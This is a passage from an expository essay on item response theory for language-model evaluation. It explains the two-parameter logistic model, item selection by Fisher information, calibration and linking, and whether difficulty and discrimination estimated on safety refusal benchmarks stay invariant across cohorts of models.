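# How item parameters depend on which language models they are calibrated on

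## What item response theory estimates, and what it means to calibrate items on language models

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that psychologists and educational testers developed for exams. It describes each question by a few numbers, such as its difficulty, and each test-taker by a position on a scale. It uses these to calculate the probability that the test-taker will give a particular answer. Researchers who evaluate AI systems now apply IRT to language models, treating each model as a test-taker.

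Suppose a team has written 100 harmful requests and collected responses to each from 60 language models. It scores a response 1 if the model refused and 0 if it complied. Running all 100 prompts on every new model is slow and expensive, so the team wants to keep the 20 that best distinguish the models. These should be prompts that generally strict models refuse and generally lax ones comply with. Some prompts don't help because all 60 models refuse them. Others split the models, but in a way unrelated to how they behave on the rest of the prompts.

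IRT makes that idea exact. Each prompt is an item, and the 60 models are the cohort, the set of language models whose responses go into one analysis. The trait, written θ, is the quantity the team hopes to measure, here how readily a model refuses. The team cannot observe the trait directly and has to infer it from the responses.

### The two-parameter model

Most of the work on language models uses the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL. It gives the probability P that a respondent with trait level θ produces the response scored 1:

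P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If an item has a = 2 and b = 0, the exponential term for a language model at θ = −1 is exp(2), or about 7.39, so P is 1/8.39, or 0.12. P is 0.50 at θ = 0 and 0.88 at θ = 1. Plotting P against θ gives an S-shaped line, the item's response curve (textbooks call it the item characteristic curve).

The number b is the item's difficulty, the trait level at which a respondent has an even chance of giving the scored response. Changing b from 0 to 1 shifts the curve to the right, so the model at θ = 1 refuses half the time and the model at θ = 0 only 12% of the time. The number a is the discrimination, which sets how steeply the curve climbs. If a drops from 2 to 0.5 while b stays at 0, the three probabilities become 0.38, 0.50 and 0.62, and a single refusal is weak evidence of which model produced it.

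Real items vary a great deal in this respect. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) drew rough response curves for questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They sorted 66 models into six equal bins by their score on the rest of the test, then plotted each bin's average score on a single question. One question's curve rose steadily, and scores on it had a 0.84 correlation with scores on the rest of the test. For two other questions the correlation was near zero or negative, so models that did well on the rest of the test tended to do no better on these, or to do worse.

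A simpler alternative, the Rasch model, gives all items the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested that restriction on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it on all eight. Fitted discriminations differed by roughly a factor of ten within each benchmark. However, the Rasch model did better on seven of the eight when judged by the BIC, a common measure that penalises extra parameters heavily. A team that wants to find the prompts with the highest discrimination still needs a model in which discrimination can vary, and the 2PL is the simplest model that allows this.

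### How selection by information works

To choose items, the team needs to know how much one response narrows the estimate of a model's trait. The usual measure is Fisher information, which for the 2PL is

I = a²P(1 − P)

The factor P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half. If a model was going to refuse a prompt with 98% probability anyway, the refusal is hardly news. The factor a² rewards steepness, and Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, note that information peaks at a²/4, where θ equals b. Doubling the discrimination therefore quadruples the peak. The gain is local, though. Here is the information from two items that both have difficulty 0:

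| Trait level θ | Item with a = 2 | Item with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The steep item is four times as informative as the flat one for a model located at the item's difficulty, but less informative for a model two units away. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of a trait estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. With twenty copies of the steep item, the standard error would be about 0.22 for a model at θ = 0 and about 0.84 for a model at θ = 2.

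A simple selection rule is to add up the information each prompt gives at the trait levels of all 60 models, then keep the 20 prompts with the largest sums. This favours steep prompts whose difficulty is close to the trait levels of many models in the cohort. A very steep prompt with a difficulty of 4 has a sum close to zero if no model in the cohort has a trait level near 4.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, ran almost the same exercise as the team. One of their six benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests, has 100 prompts, and they had results on it from 77 models. In each of many random splits, they calibrated the items and selected prompts using 67 models, then checked whether the short test ranked the other ten as the full test did. With 20 prompts, the rule just described gave a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.75 for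 randomly chosen prompts. A more careful rule, which adds whichever prompt most reduces the models' combined standard errors, reached 0.90.

A much cruder method, which uses no IRT and keeps the prompts on which the models split most evenly, reached 0.92. At this scale, then, disagreement within the cohort seems to capture most of what the information formula measures. The ten test models came from the same pool as the 67, so these results don't show how the 20 prompts would perform on a different pool.

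### Calibrating on a cohort

The formulas above assume that a and b are known for every item and θ for every model. The team must first estimate these values from a table of ones and zeros, a step called calibration. Truong and Koyejo (2025) call this table the response matrix in *AI Measurement Science*. Each row is a model, and each column is an item. In the example, the team must estimate 60 traits and 200 item parameters from a matrix with 6,000 entries.

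*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) describes one method, which alternates between estimating the traits and estimating the item parameters. It starts with rough guesses from the raw scores. It then holds the item parameters fixed and finds the trait level that best fits each row, holds the traits fixed and finds the a and b that best fit each column, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Other programs assume a bell curve of traits and average over it while they estimate the items, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did. Both methods estimate the traits and the item parameters from the same matrix, with no outside standard of strictness to check them against. An item gets a high discrimination when the models that look strict on it also look strict on the other items.

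The matrix also does not determine the scale. Adding 1 to every trait and every difficulty changes no probability, and neither does halving all of these values while doubling every discrimination. Analysts therefore have to fix the origin and the unit by convention, often by giving the cohort's traits a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A difficulty of 0 then means that the average model *in this cohort* has an even chance of refusing. If a second cohort were one unit stricter on average and half as spread out, the same convention would give an item with a = 2 and b = 0 the values a = 1 and b = −2, although every model would still respond to it exactly as before. Testers undo such shifts by linking, which puts two calibrations on one scale through shared items or shared respondents.

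Takayama and Shimizu multiply a by 1.702 inside the formula, so the steep item above would have a discrimination of 1.18 in their units. Anyone comparing published discriminations should first check whether the formula includes this constant.

Before fitting, analysts usually drop some items. If all 60 models refuse a prompt, no finite difficulty b fits best, because lowering b always improves the fit slightly. The prompt also provides no information about how these models differ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues began with 5,255 items and kept 5,067 after removing the unanswered ones and those on which every model scored the same. Spagliardi and colleagues dropped items whose variance across models was 0.01 or less. With 60 models, that removes only unanimous items, since a single dissenting model raises the variance to 0.016.

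Other filters remove more items. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, discarded every item that more than 95% of their models answered correctly and every item whose correlation with the total score was below 0.1.

A discarded prompt may have nothing wrong with it, and adding one compliant model to the cohort could have kept it in. The cohort therefore determines which items are analyzed, before any difficulty or discrimination is estimated. This can matter a good deal on safety benchmarks. In the data of Spagliardi and colleagues, 67 of the 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time on a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, so the models must have been nearly unanimous on a large share of the items.

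### Scoring value items

IRT's vocabulary comes from exams, where answers are right or wrong. The refusal prompts in the example are value items, which the team scores for what a model favours, permits or refuses, regardless of what it knows. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) call traits of this kind "propensities" in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. A companion work, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do.

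The same equation applies to refusal items, but its parameters have different meanings. A high θ means that a model refuses more, and a high difficulty means that only the strictest models refuse the prompt. Neither reflects skill, but papers often keep the original terms. Spagliardi and colleagues, for example, write of a model's "latent safety ability".

Whether more of the tendency is better is a separate question, and the scoring can hide it. The benchmarks of harmful requests that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used generally score a refusal as 1, the score for good behaviour. OR-Bench-Hard, whose requests only look harmful, gives that score for answering. Models that did well on two of the harmful-request benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. The natural interpretation is that all three measure one tendency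 to refuse, with OR-Bench-Hard scored in reverse.

Scoring compliance, rather than refusal, as 1 changes the sign of every θ and every b but leaves every a unchanged, so the choice of direction does not affect how discriminating an item looks. The direction does matter when someone averages several benchmarks into one safety score, because items scored in opposite directions then cancel each other.

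Value items can measure political leaning as well as refusal. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) wrote 105 political prompts and analysed the responses in two stages. They first fitted a 2PL with declining to answer as the scored response. They then placed the remaining answers on a four-step scale of agreement and fitted an extension of the 2PL for ordered categories, with the trait running from left to right. A single prompt can therefore yield two items, one about avoidance and one about leaning.

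The 2PL curve can only rise, which is the wrong shape for some value items, though exams seldom expose this limitation. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value. Reckless and very cautious models both miss it, so the probability of choosing it rises with risk aversion and then falls. To model this, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two logistic curves, which gives a hill-shaped curve instead of an S-shaped one. A rising curve is a reasonable assumption for items scored on the tendency itself, such as whether a model refuses or complies. But if the scored response is a middle position, a fitted 2PL would probably give a low discrimination to a prompt that separates models quite well.

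### Small cohorts

Testers of people calibrate on large samples. Human datasets tend to have thousands of test-takers, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out, and *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) describes large-scale pretesting as the traditional source of discrimination values. Jiang and colleagues add that good practice calls for a representative sample. Language-model cohorts are mostly far smaller:

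| Calibration | Models in the cohort | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 6 | political prompts |
| Spagliardi and colleagues | 29 to 82 | six safety benchmarks |
| Hofmann and colleagues | 102 | six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | up to 192 | eight safety benchmarks |
| Li and colleagues | more than 3,000 | five general benchmarks |

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a classical recommendation of at least 200 respondents for a stable 2PL, and reports that its own 2PL, fitted to 15 models, did not converge. The large cohort in the last row was possible because a public leaderboard had already run thousands of open models on the same questions. No comparable dataset exists for value items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their study of 192 models as the largest psychometric analysis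 of safety evaluations so far.

Asking the same models again does not help much. Wachter and colleagues collected 105 responses to each prompt from each of six models and counted them as 630 respondents, to meet a rule of thumb that a sample should be at least five times the number of items. Takayama and Shimizu object to this kind of counting in general, because repeated queries may average out the randomness in one model's answers but do not create new independent respondents. That seems right, and it would leave the political prompts with six respondents, four of them versions that Wachter and colleagues had fine-tuned to lean left or right.

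Having few models makes every estimate noisier. Another difficulty is that language models are not a random sample from a stable population. The 60 models in the example are the ones that were available. Many of them share a developer or training data, and successors will soon replace most of them. The online textbook for Stanford University's course on AI measurement lists item difficulties that become outdated among the problems the field "has barely begun to address".

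Parameter invariance is the claim in IRT that calibrating on another 60 models would have given the same discriminations and difficulties, once both sets of numbers were on one scale. If the claim holds for language models, the team can keep using its 20 prompts on models released next year. Otherwise, it has found the 20 prompts that best separated these particular 60 models, and it will have to calibrate again.

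## The view that item parameters belong to the item

The oldest view is that difficulty and discrimination belong to the prompt, as mass belongs to a stone. On this view, the team needs a cohort of models to find the values, but any suitable cohort would lead to the same ones, so the team can keep its 20 prompts. Dorans (1990), in *Item Parameter Invariance*, and Hambleton (1994), in *Item Response Theory*, both call this idea the cornerstone of IRT.

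The idea grew out of a practical complaint that the statistics used before IRT change with the people who take the exam. Testers described a question by its pass rate and by the correlation between passing it and the total score, and both depend on the group tested. The meaning of a person's score also depended on the comparison group. Wright, in *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, a talk from 1967, pointed out that the same score could put someone at the 80th percentile among college men and above the 99th among high school juniors. People accept a man's height without asking which yardstick measured it, and Wright wanted mental tests to work the same way.

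Two arguments support the view, one from the American psychometrician Frederic Lord and the other from Georg Rasch, the Danish mathematician after whom the Rasch model is named.

### Lord's argument: a response curve is a regression

A regression gives the average of one quantity at each value of another, such as people's average weight at each height. If a survey includes twice as many tall people, its overall average weight goes up, but the average weight of people who are 180 cm tall stays the same.

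Lord argues that a response curve is a regression of this kind. When an item is scored 1 or 0, the average score among respondents at one trait level is the probability of a 1. The regression of the item on the trait is therefore the same function as the response curve, as Birnbaum (1968) notes in *Some Latent Trait Models*. Birnbaum assumes nothing about how the trait is distributed. Adding strict models to a cohort puts more models at the upper end of the curve without moving it.

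Under the 2PL, an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 has a pass probability of 0.18 at θ = −0.5, 0.50 at θ = 0.5 and 0.82 at θ = 1.5, where a pass is the scored response. In cohort A, half the models are at −0.5 and half at 0.5, so the pass rate is 0.34. In cohort B, half are at 0.5 and half at 1.5, so the pass rate is 0.66. By pass rate, the same item is hard for cohort A and easy for cohort B.

The parameters are the same in both cohorts, which is easiest to check by converting the probabilities to log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). In the 2PL, the log-odds are a(θ − b), a straight line with slope a that crosses zero at θ = b. In cohort A, they rise from −1.5 to 0 as θ goes from −0.5 to 0.5. In cohort B, they rise from 0 to 1.5 as θ goes from 0.5 to 1.5. Both pairs of points lie on the line with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5.

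Hambleton explains why older measures of discrimination lacked this property. The slope of a regression line is the same in any subpopulation chosen along the horizontal axis, whereas a correlation depends on how varied the subpopulation is. Suppose cohort C has half its models at −0.5 and half at 1.5. The correlation between the trait and passing the item is 0.33 in cohorts A and B but 0.64 in cohort C, only because the models in C are further apart on the trait. A team that filters prompts by their correlation with the total score, as Li and colleagues did, is therefore using a number that depends partly on the cohort.

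All of this assumes that the trait levels are known. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, describes a procedure for finding the curves when the levels are unknown, which he credits to the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker. Testers give a very long test of one ability to a very large group and treat people with the same total score as equally able. For each item, they plot the percentage who answer correctly at each score. They then stretch or compress the score axis until every item's plot has the assumed S shape. If they succeed, the rescaled axis is the trait scale, and each item's parameters follow from its plot. Lord concedes that if no rescaling works, the theory does not apply.

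The theory could turn out to be wrong at the stretching step. We can always stretch the axis to suit a single item, so, as Birnbaum observes, the shape of one curve is a matter of definition. Once that item has fixed the axis, the shapes of all the other curves depend on the responses, and they may not fit the theory.

Lord used the cumulative normal curve for his S shape. Birnbaum replaced it with the logistic curve, which stays within 0.01 of the normal curve if the exponent includes a factor of 1.7. This is why some published formulas contain the constant 1.702.

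### Rasch's argument: the trait cancels

Rasch (1961), quoted in Tutz's *Invariance of comparisons* (2024), required that a comparison of two items give the same result whichever individuals the tester used. In the Rasch model, where every discrimination is 1, simple counting is enough to meet this requirement.

Suppose that a model with trait level θ answers two items, with difficulties b₁ and b₂. The probability that it passes item 1 and fails item 2 is

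P₁(1 − P₂) = exp(θ − b₁) / D

and the probability that it fails item 1 and passes item 2 is

P₂(1 − P₁) = exp(θ − b₂) / D

where D stands for [1 + exp(θ − b₁)][1 + exp(θ − b₂)] in both lines. Now consider only the models that pass exactly one of the two items. The chance that the item they passed is item 1 is

exp(θ − b₁) / [exp(θ − b₁) + exp(θ − b₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(b₁ − b₂)]

D and exp(θ) cancel, so the chance that a model passing exactly one item passes the easier one depends only on the difference between the items' difficulties. With b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1, that chance is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. Half of all models at θ = 0 pass exactly one of these items, compared with 16% at θ = 3. But in both groups, 73% of the models that pass exactly one item pass the easier one.

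The team could estimate the gap in difficulty between two prompts without estimating how strict any of the models is. If 100 models refuse exactly one of the two prompts, and 73 of them refuse the first, the estimated gap is log(73/27), or 0.99. Programs extend this method to a whole test by comparing response patterns among respondents with the same total score.

The cancellation fails in the 2PL. There the odds of passing only item 1, against passing only item 2, are

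exp[a₁(θ − b₁) − a₂(θ − b₂)]

and θ drops out only if a₁ equals a₂. Keep the difficulties at 0 and 1, but let item 1 have a discrimination of 2 and item 2 a discrimination of 1. The chance that the single pass is on item 1 is then 0.27 for models at θ = −2, 0.73 at θ = 0 and 0.95 at θ = 2. Which item looks easier now depends on the models that the team asks. Conditioning on the total score doesn't help either. As Birnbaum shows, what the responses reveal about θ in the 2PL is contained in a weighted score, in which each item counts in proportion to its discrimination. Analysts can't compute that score until they know the discriminations, which are part of what they want to estimate.

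Wright concluded that a discrimination parameter is "fatal to objectivity" and that testers should select items that discriminate equally. Hambleton objected that scientists normally change a model that doesn't fit the data, and that a tester who instead deletes the misfitting items changes the ability that the test measures.

The evidence supports Hambleton, at least on whether discriminations really differ. In five language tests that Birnbaum cites, with a sample of 3,805 examinees, correlations between item and total scores varied at least five times as much as sampling error could explain. On the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed, fitted discriminations differed about tenfold. A team that removed prompts until the Rasch model fitted would probably end up with a scale that measures something narrower than refusal.

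Tutz shows that Rasch's separation of items from respondents applies more widely than many of its admirers believed. As a property of the model, it holds whenever all items share one curve shape, logistic or not, and differ only in position. It doesn't hold for the 2PL, in which items differ in steepness, so for most of the work on language models the case for invariance has to rest on Lord's argument. Losing the cancellation doesn't refute invariance in the 2PL, but it means that errors in the estimated traits, or in the assumed distribution of traits, can affect the estimated item parameters.

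Wright also analyzed the responses of 976 beginning law students to 48 reading questions from the Law School Admission Test. To create what he called the worst possible situation, he calibrated the test once on the 325 lowest scorers, who each got at most 23 questions right, and once on the 303 highest, who each got at least 33. Each calibration yields a curve that converts a raw score into an ability, and the two curves nearly coincided.

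This result is weaker evidence about single items than it looks, because in the Rasch model the conversion curve depends on the whole collection of difficulties and not on which item has which. If two questions had swapped difficulties between the groups, the curves would have matched just as well. A more direct check, which Hambleton recommends, is to plot each item's difficulty in one sample against its difficulty in the other and see whether the points fall on a straight line. But scatter around the line can come from either a model that doesn't fit or poor estimates, and the plot doesn't show which.

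Wright also tested whether ability estimates depend on which questions are used, by splitting the 48 questions into an easy half and a hard half. Students averaged 6.78 more correct answers on the easy half, but the abilities estimated from the two halves differed by only 0.06 units on average. The differences for individual students were about as large as measurement error alone would produce. This second kind of invariance would let the team compare one model's score on 20 prompts with another's on a different 20.

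### What the scale leaves open

Lord could standardise the trait without loss of generality because he had one group of examinees. Standardising two cohorts separately produces two scales, and invariance holds only after the team has aligned them. If a cohort has mean μ and standard deviation σ on some common scale, standardising it turns an item's parameters into

a′ = aσ and b′ = (b − μ)/σ

For the item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the results are:

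| Cohort | Trait levels | μ | σ | Pass rate | a′ | b′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.75 | −1 |
| C | −0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 |

Cohorts A and B give the same discrimination but put the difficulty two units apart. The item shows half as much discrimination in cohort A as in cohort C because cohort A has half the spread. These differences come from the cohorts, not the item. If next year's models are more alike in strictness than this year's, a standardised calibration will make every prompt look less discriminating, and the team may wrongly conclude that the prompts themselves have got worse.

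Linking removes the differences, and Cook and Eignor, in *IRT Equating Methods*, a teaching module for testers, present procedures for it. The team doesn't know μ or σ, but it can work out the conversion from items that both cohorts answered. A difficulty on B's scale becomes one on A's scale through

b_A = k·b_B + m

and the discriminations convert through a_A = a_B/k. Suppose that both cohorts also answered an item with a = 1 and b = 0 on the common scale. Its standardised difficulty is 0 in cohort A and −2 in cohort B, while the first item has 1 and −1. Both items differ by exactly 2, so k = 1 and m = 2, and adding 2 to every difficulty from cohort B completes the link. Going from C to A, the same two items give k = 2 and m = 1. The discrimination of 1.50 becomes 0.75, as it should.

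The shared items in this calculation are anchor items, which the team assumes behave alike in both cohorts. Two would be enough if the estimates were exact, but in practice a team needs more because noise in any one anchor's estimates shifts the whole scale.

Anchor items cannot reveal a change that shifts every item equally. If every prompt became one unit easier for newer models to refuse, the responses would look the same as if the prompts had not changed and the newer models were one unit stricter. The view that parameters belong to the item is therefore testable only for the items' positions and slopes relative to each other. The team can partly solve this problem by including some of the same models in both cohorts and using their trait levels to link the two, provided that it can still run the old versions.

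### The conditions for invariance

Lord's argument holds only if the same response curves fit both populations, a single trait drives the responses, and a model's answers are independent of each other once its trait level is known. Psychometricians call this last condition local independence.

The comparison with height and weight shows why the argument needs a single trait. Surveying more tall people leaves the average weight at 180 cm unchanged, but surveying more weightlifters raises it, because weightlifters have more muscle than other people of the same height. The equivalent for refusal prompts would be a second tendency that affects responses to some prompts and is more common in one cohort of models.

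Local independence fails when responses to two prompts share a cause other than the trait. For example, if the prompts are near copies, a model that misreads one will probably misread the other. The calibration then counts the same evidence twice, and it tends to overestimate both prompts' discriminations because the responses to them are so similar.

Hambleton calls invariance and model fit equivalent concepts. If the 2PL fits everyone in a population that includes both cohorts, invariance follows logically. This makes the view hard to attack in principle, but the team can't use the derivation alone to decide whether to keep its prompts. It also needs to test whether one set of curves fits both this year's models and next year's.

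### Invariant parameters, unstable estimates

Hambleton takes from Lord a distinction between item parameters and their estimates. He says some critics confuse the two when they argue that parameters can't be invariant if testers have to choose their samples with care. Suppose that all the models in a cohort are at θ = 0.5. Half of them will pass an item with difficulty b = 0.5, whether its discrimination a is 0.5, 1.5 or 5. The cohort therefore provides no information about the item's discrimination, even though the item has a definite one. A cohort of weak models is similarly poor for calibrating hard items.

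The Rasch model has the same problem. Its supporters used to speak of sample-independent estimation, which van der Linden (1993), in *Sample Independency in the Rasch Model?*, calls a contradiction in terms. His example is estimating one person's ability from different sets of items, but the same reasoning applies to estimating one item's difficulty from different cohorts. Both the variance and the bias of an estimate depend on the sample. The Rasch model does guarantee consistency, meaning that estimates from different samples approach the same value as the samples grow.

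Invariance is a claim about the true parameter values, while stability concerns how closely estimates recover them. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* measures stability by the correlation and the deviation between true and estimated parameters. This requires simulated data, since nobody knows the true parameters of a real item. The errors can be sizeable even when the model is exactly right. Tutz simulated 100 respondents answering six items that followed the Rasch model, and the best of three methods missed the true difficulties by 0.23 units on average. Many cohorts of language models have 100 or fewer members.

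A 2021 simulation fitted the Rasch model and the 2PL to data from 12 scenarios of convenience sampling, in which testers calibrate on whichever respondents they can easily get. The item estimates could be accurate despite the biased samples, provided that the model fit the data, the test was not short and the sample was large.

This result is encouraging for language models in one respect, because every cohort of them is a convenience sample. Benchmarks also tend to have plenty of items, but few cohorts are large. The first proviso, that respondents follow the item response model, is the point in dispute. The result can't show that language models meet it, because the researchers programmed the simulated respondents to follow the item response model.

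### Fixed parameters for language models

Several projects already treat item parameters as carrying over from one set of language models to another. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) uses the Rasch model this way. It estimates the difficulty of each question in a calibration phase, then uses adaptive testing to choose questions suited to each new model. Three other projects provide more evidence on whether this works.

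In Fluid Benchmarking, Hofmann and colleagues calibrated a separate 2PL for each of six benchmarks on 102 models from a public leaderboard. They then held the item parameters fixed and used them to test six other models at 61 to 94 checkpoints during training, always choosing the item with the most information at the current trait estimate. To check the results' validity, they compared each checkpoint's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another benchmark of the same capability. With ten adaptively chosen items, the two ranks differed by 10.1 places on average. The difference was 20.0 for plain accuracy on ten random items and 14.1 for ten random items scored with the fixed parameters, so the parameters helped even without adaptive selection.

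Hofmann and colleagues excluded the six test models and their close relatives from the calibration, so this is a fair test of transfer to unfamiliar models. But they did not split the models by release date, so the test doesn't isolate transfer to later models. They also did not recalibrate the items on a second cohort to see whether a and b stayed the same. They recommend updating the calibration regularly, because all the items that none of the 102 models answered correctly get the same maximum difficulty, and stronger models would soon start answering them correctly. That advice is compatible with invariance, because those items may well have fixed difficulties that the first cohort was too weak to measure.

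*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) takes the idea further. GIM is a benchmark from Meta with 820 problems that combine several kinds of reasoning. Patel and colleagues fitted a version of the 2PL that allows partial credit and adjusts for the leniency of five AI judges. They calibrated it on 53 configurations, nearly all of them a model at a particular thinking level. They froze the item parameters and released those of the 615 public problems, so that anyone can place future models on the same scale without recalibrating.

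As a check, Patel and colleagues removed one configuration at a time, recalibrated on the others, and scored the removed one with the new parameters. Across 47 configurations, no configuration's trait estimate changed by more than 0.063, on a leaderboard that spans about three units. They conclude that the item bank is ready for future models.

That conclusion seems stronger than the check supports. The check included no later models, since every configuration came from the original cohort. When one was removed, other thinking levels of the same model usually stayed in the calibration. Trait estimates can also be stable when item parameters are less so, because each estimate averages over hundreds of problems. When Patel and colleagues changed the judge in *GIM*, the models' trait estimates under the two judges correlated at 0.996, but the item difficulties and discriminations correlated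 at only 0.91. That much instability in the items is acceptable for ranking models, but it is more of a concern for a team picking out its 20 best prompts.

In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to a growing collection of benchmarks. They calibrate the first dataset on a set of reference models, group its items by their parameters and keep one typical item from each group as an anchor. For each new dataset, they estimate the item parameters while holding those of the earlier anchors fixed, which puts the new items on the old scale. They then give a new model only the anchors and use its answers to predict its accuracy on the remaining items. Their version of the 2PL relaxes the one-trait condition by allowing several traits.

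They tried this on 395 models with six datasets and on 428 models with the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by two to three percentage points. On the six datasets, the predicted ranking of models correlated 0.94 with the true ranking, the same as when they re-estimated all the parameters at every step. Random questions did nearly as well, at 0.91. The gap was wider with 25 questions per dataset, at 0.88 for anchors and 0.82 for random questions.

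When Habba and colleagues simply chose the most discriminating items as anchors, the prediction error was substantially higher, because those items covered only a narrow part of the scale. On the six datasets, predictions were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at about 100.

Habba and colleagues simulated the passage of time only by adding datasets, in random order, as if the benchmark were growing over the years. They describe no test in which the reference models were older than the evaluated models. Fixing the anchors' parameters barely reduced accuracy, as expected if item parameters are invariant. But there was little reason to expect re-estimation to change those parameters, because the models came from the same pool.

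## The view that item parameters describe an item only for a given set of models

On a rival view, difficulty and discrimination describe how a prompt behaves among a particular set of models. Another set can give the prompt different values even if the estimates contain no error, just as a stone's weight differs from planet to planet.

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted the 2PL to six safety benchmarks. They write that the parameters are specific to the models they evaluated and "should not be interpreted as intrinsic properties of the items themselves". In a post about their study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also warn that future models will need their own calibration.

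### Invariance as a hypothesis to test

Invariance, stated as an equation between an item's parameters in two named populations, can hold for one item and fail for another, and using a 2PL model doesn't guarantee it. Researchers often assume that IRT models do guarantee invariance, which Rupp calls a myth in *Investigations of parameter invariance in IRT models*. Rupp also asks for a precise mathematical definition of invariance to replace the looser philosophical one.

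One of Rupp's four studies shows that a high correlation between two sets of estimates is not enough to establish invariance, because the correlation can be high even when whole groups differ. If every difficulty were one unit higher in the second population, the correlation would still be perfect.

Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, show how to test this properly. In their study, 540 students in Minnesota and 598 in Nanjing rated how nervous, worried, jittery, tense and distressed they felt. They compared the two groups' factor loadings, the counterpart of item discriminations. When each group had its own standardised scale, the loadings seemed to differ considerably, because moods varied less in Nanjing. After they used "nervous" to put both groups on one scale, most of the loadings were similar. The exception was "distressed", at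 1.10 in Minnesota and 1.57 in Nanjing.

On the separate scales, those two loadings are about 0.91 and 0.85, so the one adjective that actually differed would have looked almost stable. Reise and colleagues also show that the groups can still be compared when a few items differ in this way, as long as enough of the others are invariant. Invariance is therefore a matter of degree, and the practical question is what could make many items non-invariant at once.

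### How an omitted trait changes a discrimination

The strongest argument for the cohort-relative view is that responses may depend on a second trait that the analysis leaves out. Suppose that a prompt hides a harmful request inside a long story. Whether a model refuses depends on how strict it is, θ₁, and on how well it spots the hidden request, θ₂. The log-odds of a refusal are

log(P/(1 − P)) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

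where a₁ and a₂ are the prompt's discriminations on the two traits and d is a constant that makes refusal less likely as it rises. These three numbers never change in what follows.

The team fits an ordinary 2PL with one trait. If nearly all its other prompts measure strictness alone, that trait will be θ₁. In any given cohort, though, the two traits may be related:

θ₂ = γθ₁ + noise, where the noise has variance τ²

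The coefficient γ is positive if stricter models tend to be better at spotting hidden requests, and negative if they tend to be worse. Substituting this into the first equation gives

log(P/(1 − P)) = (a₁ + a₂γ)θ₁ − d + a₂ × noise

The slope on strictness now contains γ, which is a fact about the cohort and not about the prompt.

The noise matters too. Models that are equally strict differ in how well they spot the request, so their curves sit further to the left or right. The team sees only the average of those curves, which is flatter than any one of them. For normally distributed noise, a standard approximation, given in *Estimation of logistic regression parameters for complex survey data* (2023), divides the slope by √(1 + c²σ²). Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the log-odds, which is a₂²τ², and c is 16√3/(15π), so c² is about 0.35. The discrimination that the team estimates is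 therefore roughly

a ≈ (a₁ + a₂γ) / √(1 + 0.35·a₂²τ²)

Take two cohorts with τ² = 0.5, one with γ = 0.7 and the other with γ = −0.7. If strictness has a standard deviation of 1 in both, the spread of θ₂ is also the same in both, and only the correlation between the traits has changed sign. For four prompts that all have a₁ = 1, the formula gives these discriminations:

| Discrimination on the omitted trait (a₂) | Cohort with γ = 0.7 | Cohort with γ = −0.7 |
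|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.85 | −0.31 |

The order of the four prompts reverses between the two cohorts. In the first cohort, 17% of models at θ₁ = −1 and 83% at θ₁ = 1 refuse a prompt with a₂ = 1 and d = 0. In the second, the figures are 43% and 57%. The prompt's maximum information, a²/4, falls from 0.62 to 0.02.

Strict models would appear to refuse the prompt in the last row less often than lax ones. Some software can't report such a negative discrimination. Spagliardi and colleagues used a program whose default settings force every discrimination to be positive, so a prompt like this would probably get a value near zero.

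Difficulty also depends on the cohort. It is the value of θ₁ at which the one-trait curve crosses one half, d/(a₁ + a₂γ). With d = 0.5 and a₂ = 1, the difficulty is 0.29 in the first cohort and 1.67 in the second. If every model in the first cohort became one unit better at spotting hidden requests, the omitted trait, with no change in strictness, the difficulty would drop from 0.29 to −0.29.

Linking can't remove these differences. Strictness has the same mean and spread in both cohorts, so the two scales already agree, and the prompt with a₂ = 0 has the same discrimination in each. No single conversion could leave that prompt unchanged and also correct the others. A larger cohort wouldn't help either, because the values in the table are what the team would get from an unlimited number of models. Estimates from small cohorts are also noisy, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found when they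 calibrated on separate halves of their models.

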